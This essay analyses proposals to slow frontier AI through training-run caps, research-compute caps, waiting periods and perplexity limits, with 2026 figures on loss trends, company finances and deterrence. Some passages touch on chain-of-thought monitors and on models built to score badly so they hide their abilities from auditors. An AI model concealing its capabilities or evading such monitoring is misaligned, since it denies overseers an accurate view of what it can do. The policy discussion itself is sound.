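Distillation lets a developer put much of a large model's ability into a smaller one. A company may train a large model mainly for this purpose. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's outputs. This is plausible given Anthropic's prices, which were $75 per million output tokens for the earlier Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis suggested that OpenAI was doing the same with a large model called Orion.

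A cap that counts only the small model's own training run would miss the compute used to train its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce training compute by up to about 10x, and want regulators to adjust for it. With a 10x adjustment, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25 and exceed a legal cap of 10^25. A stricter rule would add the teacher's full training compute to the student's. Either rule requires regulators to know where the training data came from, which is hard to establish if a developer secretly collects another company's model outputs, as American companies have accused Chinese rivals of doing.

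If everyone obeys a cap, distillation alone can't produce models more capable than existing ones, but it can do more when combined with extra inference. A developer can let a model trained near the cap search for a long time, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train a successor to produce similar solutions directly. The successor can then search further. Each training run stays below the cap, although a chain of four runs at 9 × 10^24 FLOP adds up to 3.6 × 10^25. A rule that counted the chain's total compute would stop this sooner, but it would also apply to much ordinary development, in which companies use one generation of models to prepare data for the next.

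A regulator could avoid tracing data by judging models on their performance. An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Such a cap would cover any gains from reinforcement learning and distillation, and it would cover gains from inference if the tests allowed enough computation. But it's close to a halt as defined in the first section, since someone has to predict the model's ability before training.

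### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's figures now make it very doubtful that pretraining is reaching its limits, though Caputo could cite growing evidence for this in early 2025. According to Cotra and colleagues, the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would take under five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects further major abilities. At the old rate, it would take almost three years.

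OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a similar but more specific explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used its spare chips for a quick series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. If gw is right, the steep fall is partly a one-off catch-up and may not continue at the same rate. Larger runs would also have contributed to the progress, so a cap during those months could have prevented some of it.

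OpenAI did not disclose how much its training runs grew, so it is unclear how much a cap would have prevented. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. A cap near OpenAI's earlier run sizes would not have stopped it from reaching 0.76 if the gain came mostly from better methods, but would have been a serious obstacle if OpenAI used ten times the compute.

Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have allowed all of those models. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't cover the unreleased model from November, which has a much lower loss than earlier Claude models.

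The acceleration could partly be an artefact too, because OpenAI's sample consists of code. Raschka mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in the training data. If OpenAI increased that share, loss on code could have fallen faster than loss on other text. Two other companies' results make it unlikely that this explains everything. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokenizer, far better than GPT-4 and close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

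### Are today's pretrained models good enough?

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a successful solution only if the model sometimes finds one. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly contain no success to learn from. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in a hundred, 1,000 attempts will contain about ten successes. Raschka's view, which is close to Pachocki's, is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it.

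OpenAI's history gives this view some support. Pachocki says GPT-4 was good at using written chains of reasoning, which prompted the company to develop reasoning models. He reports that OpenAI has been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on the weaker models had apparently not been enough. But OpenAI may also have improved its post-training methods over the same period, so the lower log-perplexity may not be the only cause.

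Even if each advance in post-training requires a certain quality of pretraining, existing pretrained models may already be good enough for the step that matters most, automating AI research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn these models into a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. They give no measurement for this and say it is unclear how far further progress depends on better pretraining. OpenAI's large gains during the years when its pretrained models were little better than GPT-4 support their view. The mathematics results point the other way, though they came from a model that OpenAI has now trained and could keep using under a cap on new runs. If Larsen and colleagues are right, a cap at today's size would come too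 late to prevent automated AI research, and the automated researchers could then look for ways to build more capable models within the cap.

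## How much delay would a ban buy, compared with other limits?

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its researchers continued smaller pretraining experiments and other work, so for those weeks the company was in much the same position as a developer under a training-run cap.

Anthropic pushed its next AI model to January because it wanted time to protect its model weights (the parameters of a trained model) against theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

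StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's statement on LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway. Another answered that moving so many researchers away from capabilities work is a real sacrifice, and a third expected that an insider would expose the pause if it were a sham. An outsider can't settle this without seeing Anthropic's training schedule.

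Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the effect far lower. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, an estimate that Lifland and his colleagues think is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's place in a race, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic could release its next model six weeks late and still reach later, more dangerous capabilities almost on schedule.

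### Why six weeks shrink to a few days

The AI Futures Model is a simulation of AI research. In the model, companies find better methods by combining compute for experiments with the labour of people and AI systems. Better methods and larger training runs make models more capable, and more capable models do more of the research, so the next improvements come sooner. To estimate the effect of a policy, the researchers run the simulation with and without it and compare the dates on which AI passes certain milestones. Lifland uses two:

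- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and can fully automate it.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can do nearly all white-collar work.

Postponing one training run does little in such a model because research continues in the meantime. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would have made research faster by a fraction s. Working without it for 42 days then sets the company back by

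42 × s / (1 + s) days

If s is 5%, the setback is two days, and if s is 8%, it is about three. If the new model would have made research 50% faster, the setback would be two weeks. The formula is much simpler than the Project's simulation, but it shows how the setback depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. It also assumes that a later model will be the first dangerous one. If the postponed model would itself have been dangerous, the danger would be delayed by the full six weeks.

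The model is best read as a structured guess. Nobody has yet seen AI systems take over AI research, so there are no data on how much this speeds up progress or how soon a shortage of chips for experiments would slow it down. The researchers estimate these numbers by judgement. The AI Futures Project reports separate results for the parameter values that its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Lifland each think most likely. Team members' median estimates of when AI would fully automate software engineering also ranged from 2027 to 2030. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the Project's latest forecasts, considers them somewhat too fast and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 slightly below 50%.

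*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. It assumes that better methods come from experimental compute, so if compute for training and experiments grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast, and a year's progress takes two years. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out an explosion driven by software alone, in which AI systems keep improving AI without more chips. The AI Futures Model allows for such an explosion, so someone who thinks it impossible should expect limits on compute to slow progress more reliably than Lifland does.

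### Estimates for other limits

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effects of two kinds of limit that would last longer than Anthropic's delay. A waiting period bars a company from using a new model for research on more capable models until some time after training. A research-compute cap limits how much of a company's compute may go to that research. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15% in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

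| Limit | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | SAR | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | SAR | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | TED-AI | about 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research compute | intelligence explosion | about a year |

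The figures for waiting periods assume that companies comply throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates. The longer waiting period and the research cap would both start in January 2027. The last row uses a slightly different milestone from the others, an intelligence explosion, which is the rapid progress that might result from AI improving AI.

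None of these estimates is for a lasting training-run cap. The first row is not evidence that such a cap would achieve almost nothing, because Anthropic's delay postpones a run without limiting its size. In January, the company can use all the chips it would have used in November, plus any that have arrived since.

A lasting cap keeps runs small for as long as it applies. By the formula in the second section, a cap that every developer obeys for two years puts them about 14 months behind where they would have been, if methods improve 3x a year and the largest runs would otherwise have grown 5x a year. If methods improve 10x a year and runs would only have doubled each year, the delay is between five and six months. These figures leave out the growing share of research that AI systems do, so they are not strictly comparable with the table. They suggest that the delay from a lasting cap could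 fall anywhere in the range covered by the longer waiting periods and the research cap.

### Limiting research compute

Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, explains why somemight prefer limiting research compute to capping training runs. According to an estimate for one company in one year, the final training of models takes only about 10% of research compute. A cap on training runs would not limit the rest, which goes to experiments, synthetic data and other work that produces most of the improvements in methods.

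Larsen and Dean give an example of how a company might now divide its chips:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The proposed cap would require the first share to fall to 15%, less than a quarter of its present size. The company could still earn money from the freed chips by using them to serve more customers or do safety research.

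How much this slows research depends on how badly researchers need compute. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a takeoff would take about six times as long at a company with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. This assumes the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and final training runs in equal proportion. If the same relation holds for smaller cuts, going from 64% to 15% would make a takeoff take about three times as long. A takeoff that would have lasted six months would then take a year longer, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate. But one that would have lasted 18 months would take about three years longer, so the delay depends heavily on how fast the takeoff would have been without the cap.

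A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more compute as the company buys chips. If a company doubles its total compute every year, 15% of its total will equal 64% of today's total in a little over two years. Larsen and Dean want to use the time gained to set up a more durable policy, since they think a year is most likely too short to make advanced AI safe.

Under the proposal, each company would log every job on its chips so that the shares can be checked. The log would record how many chip-hours the job took, who ran it, and which model and data it used. The company would convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, such as the equivalent of an H100, and use AI systems and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The rule is deliberately broad, so anything that makes models more capable counts, even if it also makes them safer. The company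 would publish the resulting shares, and an independent auditor would check them.

The hardest cases involve compute that serves both customers and research. If a company trains on the answers its models give to customers, those answers are also research data. The AI Futures Project describes a less obvious loophole, in which an outside firm rents the company's model, generates training data with it and sells the data back. In the company's log, this would look like serving a customer. The Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. Larsen and Dean concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, and say they are not very confident in any given detail of their plan.

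The Project's earlier proposal is meant to avoid having to define safety research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, code included. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. A company would have little reason to use the safety share to improve its models, because it would pay for the work and then have to share the results with all its rivals. The Project still assumes that some of the published research would make models more capable, by about as much as another 5% of compute would. But companies would be reluctant to test safety methods on their best models if publishing the results exposed how those models work, and safety research on inferior models may be less useful.

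#### Calero's layers

Calero combines a research-compute cap with a tax and a training-run cap. The research-compute cap is a fixed limit on how much compute each company may use for research in a year. Companies below that limit pay a tax that rises steeply as they use more, though small companies are exempt. The training-run cap is a backstop.

Caps and taxes suit different kinds of harm. If harm jumps once AI passes a certain level, as with a catastrophic weapon, a government needs a cap to control the amount of compute directly. If harm grows gradually, as with social disruption, a tax is more suitable because it discourages the least valuable research while letting companies pay for the most valuable. A tax also weakens over time, because companies will pay more for compute as it becomes more productive.

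The backstop, a cap on individual training runs, prevents something the research cap allows. Suppose a company uses 10^28 FLOP a year for research, and its largest training run takes 10^27 of that. If a government cuts its research compute to a tenth, the company can still do a 10^27 FLOP run by giving up all its other research. A cap on individual runs prevents this. It also takes effect immediately, while a shortage of experiments slows progress only over the medium to long term. A single enormous training run is also harder to pass off as inference than thousands of small research jobs.

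In this scheme, a ban on large models is useful but secondary. Calero leaves several practical problems open. A company could split itself into several legal entities, each with its own allowance, unless regulators count them as one company. Companies also learn from published research and from each other, so limiting each company might not slow the whole field. Like a training-run cap, a fixed allowance per company restricts only the leaders. Calero would raise a company's allowance if it proves that it can handle faster progress safely. This rewards safety work but requires someone to judge the proof.

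### Making new models wait

Amodei's waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop their successors. He sees this as a spectrum, from AI tools that clean up data, which companies have used for years, to models that build their successors without human involvement. The initial wait would be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

A waiting period slows research more when AI is quickly becoming more useful to researchers. If the speedup from AI doubles every year, a model that is 60 days older gives researchers about 89% of the speed they could have had. If the speedup doubles every two months, the older model gives them only half. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen can accept the rule without giving up much.

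The Project suggested a much stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Compared with its minimum shares for customers and safety, this would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, which is probably better if most of the danger comes late. The public might also be able to use a new model before the company's own researchers could, which would give outsiders time to find its faults.

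The estimates for SAR in the table are close to the length of one wait, and those for TED-AI are closer to two waits. This is presumably because each new generation of models must wait before helping to build the next, so the delays add up. However, Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumes that the rule covers every small improvement, while Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under Amodei's rule, a company could release a series of small improvements, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately.

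Auditors would also need to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. For example, fixing a bug in the software that runs a data centre might or might not count. The Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too easy to evade. A waiting period also does not limit what a company may train. The first dangerous model could still come from a larger training run or from human researchers, and the rule would then only prevent the company from using it to build a better one.

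### Limiting pretraining loss

Pachocki's limit on perplexity would stay in place until developers reached a milestone in monitoring AI systems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, one possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The industry would later agree on further limits, each with its own conditions.

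Pachocki sees urgency because AI systems could produce a rapid series of fundamental improvements in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He doesn't expect research on monitoring to keep up, even with AI's help. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

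The length of the delay is hard to predict because the proposed limit would last until the safety research succeeded. If researchers found a better monitor in two months, the delay would be short. If they never found one, the limit could become permanent or, more likely, collapse.

Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Mint's *Explained* lists two more weaknesses from his post: perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could achieve. As models approach that minimum, a small fall in loss means a large gain in ability, so a limit that is slightly too loose could allow much more than its designers intended.

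Jared Kaplan's objections of 4 December also concern what happens after pretraining. He fears, among other things, that the limit would drive companies towards reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues accept that the limit is incomplete but do not think this makes it harmful. They argue that once companies had agreed on one limit, they could add others for post-training. The weak point in this reply is that companies might shift their research to reinforcement learning before they added those limits.

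A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on perplexity. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite on any text that includes a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, and could briefly retrain a suspicious model to bring out hidden abilities. But companies also have honest reasons to change how they split text into tokens or what they train a model to predict. An auditor may be unable to tell an honest change from an evasive one, and Pachocki's post doesn't say who would decide.

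### Slowing down only if a danger appears

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes no limits yet. It wants governments to first identify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work, defences against misuse, or getting existing AI into wider use.

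IFP's aim is more modest than a ban's. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model released in 2026, was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models, and IFP worries that jumps of that size could come every week or day. Preventing them would still leave room for much faster progress than today's. IFP doubts the case for an immediate slowdown is strong enough, since it is unclear whether automation has sped up AI progress at all. Anthropic's measurements suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

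A conditional limit could come too late. If capabilities jump every week, a government that needs three months to confirm that a company has crossed the threshold will respond about a dozen jumps later. IFP tries to reduce this risk through preparation. Its 23 recommendations include technology for checking how data centres use their chips and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

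IFP leaves the central questions open, including which research the thresholds should cover and how long governments have to decide. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their summary of their own report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", and they are particularly worried that governments would regulate badly. Their measures are useful preparation for any of the limits above, but can't be expected to delay anything until a government uses them.

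### Does a ban store up faster progress?

Suppose a government bans training models more capable than existing ones for two years, while methods improve 3x a year. When the ban ends, developers can get nine times as much effective compute from the same chips. If the chips available for a single run have also grown 5x a year, that adds a factor of 25, for a total increase of 225x. This increase, called the overhang, would let developers make two years of progress very quickly.

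A fixed cap on the size of training runs leaves a smaller overhang, because developers keep using better methods in the runs they are allowed. After two years, they have already gained the factor of nine from better methods, and only the factor of 25 remains unused. A ceiling that falls as methods improve, like the one Yudkowsky proposed, leaves both factors unused.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if they can catch up with where they would have been without it.

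A limit could end suddenly if a law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government panics when a rival country announces a breakthrough. But a government may also plan ahead and raise the limit gradually, in which case the first condition fails.

Full catch-up is less likely than the factor of 225 suggests. Stein-Perlman points out that a run of 10^28 FLOP will go better if the company has already done one of 10^27, because engineers learn from each increase in size. New models also attract customers, investors and researchers, and help with research, so a delayed company may have less money and worse tools than it otherwise would. These losses are probably smaller under a training-run cap than under a halt, since a capped company can still sell better models every year.

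#### Early time and late speed

Calero's main objection to short pauses is that the extra time may come too early. Preparation may achieve the most in a critical window, when AI capability is just below the dangerous level, because safety researchers can then study nearly dangerous models and use them to help with the work. A six-month pause long before this window adds time when people know little about the danger. If developers catch up afterward, AI may pass through the window faster than it would have without the pause.

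Suppose AI would normally enter the window three years from now and leave it a year later. The table compares a two-year halt that starts today with a long slowdown. "Catch-up" means developers progress faster than normal after the halt until they are where they would have been without it.

| Policy | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | year 3 | year 4 | 12 months |
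| Two-year halt, no catch-up | year 5 | year 6 | 12 months |
| Two-year halt, catch-up at 1.5x speed | year 4 | year 4.7 | 8 months |
| Two-year halt, catch-up at 2x speed | year 3.5 | year 4 | 6 months |
| Half speed throughout | year 6 | year 8 | 24 months |

If development catches up at double speed, the halt gains six months before the window and loses six months inside it, and AI becomes dangerous on the same date as without a halt. Limiting development to half speed throughout gives the best result, but the limit has to last eight years instead of two.

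Larsen and colleagues reply that a limit that creates an overhang is harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time earlier does good. With catch-up at 1.5x speed, people gain a year before the window and lose four months inside it. That is worthwhile if the main task is to negotiate a treaty, pass laws or secure data centres, none of which requires nearly dangerous models. It may not be if the main task is safety research that can be done only with such models. Calero grants that a pause could still be right if nobody can tell where the danger begins, or if preparation takes so long that slower progress would not provide enough time.

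The other limits create overhangs too. Under a research-compute cap, a company could switch its chips back from customers to research when the cap ended. Under a waiting period, it would have models it had not yet used for research. Under Pachocki's limit, it would have unused pretraining methods, and a rival could steal them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict both perplexity and research into pretraining methods. An overhang also makes a limit more tempting to break, because the forbidden models get cheaper to build and the gain from building them grows.

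In a long slowdown, the overhang might stop growing. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making and selling more of them, so several years of lower demand could slow hardware progress. Calero is unsure about this. AI companies are already short of chips and may keep buying as many as they can get.

A government can reduce the danger of a sudden jump by lifting a training-run cap gradually. At the end of the two-year cap described above, developers could train models 25 times larger than the law allows. If the government then raised the cap 10x a year while the chips available for a single run kept growing 5x a year, the gap would halve each year and close after about 4.6 years. If methods also kept improving 3x a year, progress during that time would be about a quarter faster than normal on a logarithmic scale, instead of jumping all at once. But the government would have to enforce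 the cap for those additional 4.6 years, more than twice the length of the original ban.

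## Would commercial incentives defeat a ban?

All of these delays depend on companies obeying the ban. A company that secretly trained a model above the limit could reach new capabilities before its rivals, in a market where Anthropic and OpenAI alone now take in about $27 billion a quarter.

### The money at stake

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting stock options and similar securities. Companies must disclose their finances before listing shares, so outsiders know more about Anthropic's finances than about those of OpenAI, which is still private.

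| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion (company-stated) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion (company-stated) | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) |
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion, end of October (company-stated) | about $50 billion, end of November (press report) |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (share offer price) | $1.25 trillion (unnamed sources) |

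None of these figures is known to be audited. US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of later quarterly accounts, although investors can sue over false statements in either. The OpenAI figures are less reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one person familiar with the matter for the revenue figure. It also says the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's operating loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months.

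Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 had little to do with its business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the company had issued notes convertible into shares and had to record a loss on them as its shares became more valuable.

Anthropic buys computing capacity from other companies, so its nearest equivalent to capital spending is the nearly $900 billion it has promised them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by 2029. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is delivered. That is nearly half of Anthropic's annualized revenue, so the company badly needs its revenue to keep growing.

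### What is a lead of a few months worth?

Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford expects most of the value in AI to go to whoever is at the frontier. His firm put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before its listing, so he has an interest in the company, but customers do move quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and that month the model accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from over 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

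It is hard to tell how much of this came from better models, because OpenAI also cut its prices sharply. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, but also mentions problems with Fable's data retention rules and a possible summer dip in use.

The revenue gained from a lead could vary widely, as a rough calculation shows. Together, the two companies have annualized revenue of about $130 billion. If a lead moved a tenth of that from one to the other for three months, the leader would gain $3.3 billion in revenue. If the customers who switched stayed for two years, it would gain $26 billion. The gain in profit would be smaller, but the gain in market value could be larger, since 2% of Anthropic's valuation is $30 billion.

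Share prices can't show how much a lead is worth, because a $10 billion lead is less than 1% of Anthropic's value. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% the morning newspapers reported its six-week delay. Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of the company, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus five weeks earlier.

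If AI systems take over AI research, a small lead could grow, and the gain from breaking a cap could be far larger than current sales indicate. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Some of the motive isn't commercial. The Week's *Anthropic* cites the journalist Jasmine Sun, who describes Amodei as convinced that humanity's survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Someone with that conviction might break a cap even at a financial loss, although Amodei himself is campaigning for limits.

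### When does a penalty deter?

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about its expected profit complies if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the authorities detect a violation, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. If a lead is worth $10 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $20 billion.

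The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover on companies that provide general-purpose models. For a company with $70 billion in revenue, a little less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue, that is $2.1 billion. A fine of that size would not deter a violation worth $10 billion, even if detection were certain. But the fine enforces the Act's testing and reporting duties, not a cap on training. Legislators who wanted a ban could choose a much larger penalty.

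The penalty needed to deter a company also depends on whether the company keeps the forbidden model. If the authorities find the model before it has earned anything and make the company delete it, the company gains only when they fail to find it. A penalty F then deters the company if p × F > (1 − p) × G, where p is the probability that the authorities find the model and G is what the company gains if they don't.

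| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the company keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 90% | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |

If the chance of detection is 90%, deleting the model cuts the fine needed to deter a company by nine tenths. If the chance is 10%, deletion makes little difference, and the fines needed become implausibly large. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, so it could pay $20 billion fairly easily, but $100 billion would take most of that money. OpenAI, which loses more than it earns, would have more trouble paying either. Raising a fine beyond everything a company has doesn't deter it any further.

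Lawsuits after a disaster have the same weakness. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but he doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

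Other penalties change the calculation. If a government threatened to close Anthropic, its owners could lose $1.5 trillion. If the chance of detection were 50%, and the chance that the government then carried out its threat were only 2%, their expected loss would be $15 billion, more than the gain from breaking the ban. A government could also cut off the company's chips. Three months without chips would cost Anthropic about $17 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, and it might also lose many of its customers.

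Criminal liability affects the people who decide whether to break a ban more than a fine on their company does. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. A $20 billion fine on the company would cost them about $2 billion in total, just over 1% of their stake, which they would hardly notice. They would have to serve a prison sentence themselves.

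### Would money move to efficiency research?

A cap also changes how companies that obey it spend their money. Suppose a company has $1 billion for its next model. It can double the size of the training run, or it can pay researchers who will probably find methods worth a 1.5-fold increase in compute. Without a cap, it chooses the larger run. If it is already at the cap, the larger run is illegal, so it pays for better methods. These weaken a fixed cap because they allow more capable models to be trained with the same compute.

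In 1932 John Hicks proposed that when something becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. David Popp tested the idea on US patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that higher energy prices led inventors to patent more energy-saving technology. He also found that the quality of existing knowledge mattered, so money produces more inventions where earlier research has left good ideas to build on.

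Popp's result makes a shift toward efficiency research likely, but nobody has measured how strongly AI researchers respond to a limit on training runs. DeepSeek's efficient training under American chip controls fits the theory, but we can't tell whether it would have trained as efficiently with plenty of chips. The companies that turned to reasoning models in 2024, when Caputo and others thought pretraining was reaching its limits, were responding to disappointing results and a shortage of chips, not to a law.

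In the second section's example, methods improve 3x a year and the largest training runs would otherwise grow 5x a year, so a cap removes 59% of yearly progress. If the extra research raises the rate of improvement under the cap from 3x to 4x, the cap removes 49%. A capability that now needs 100 times the permitted compute would then be possible under the cap after 3.3 years instead of 4.2. The rate would have to rise to 15x to cancel the cap's effect entirely.

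An increase that large seems unlikely, at least at first. If final training runs take about 10% of research compute, as in the estimate Calero uses, a company that gave up all of them would have only about a ninth more compute for experiments. The freed compute would grow over time, because without the cap the company would have spent more each year on larger runs. Investors might also provide less money for research if the company could no longer produce the largest models.

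Companies already have good reasons to look for efficient methods. Khaleej Times cites a survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) because AI was costing more than they had budgeted. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of two of its other models. A cap would strengthen this existing incentive. A limit on research compute would restrain efficiency research too, so companies couldn't get around the cap by moving money into that research.

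### How voluntary promises have fared

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other leading companies followed with their own policies. Anthropic also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that it had since defined which capabilities would require the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

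The policy also committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about the change, the new version has regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and safety goals that Anthropic itself calls nonbinding. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others go on.

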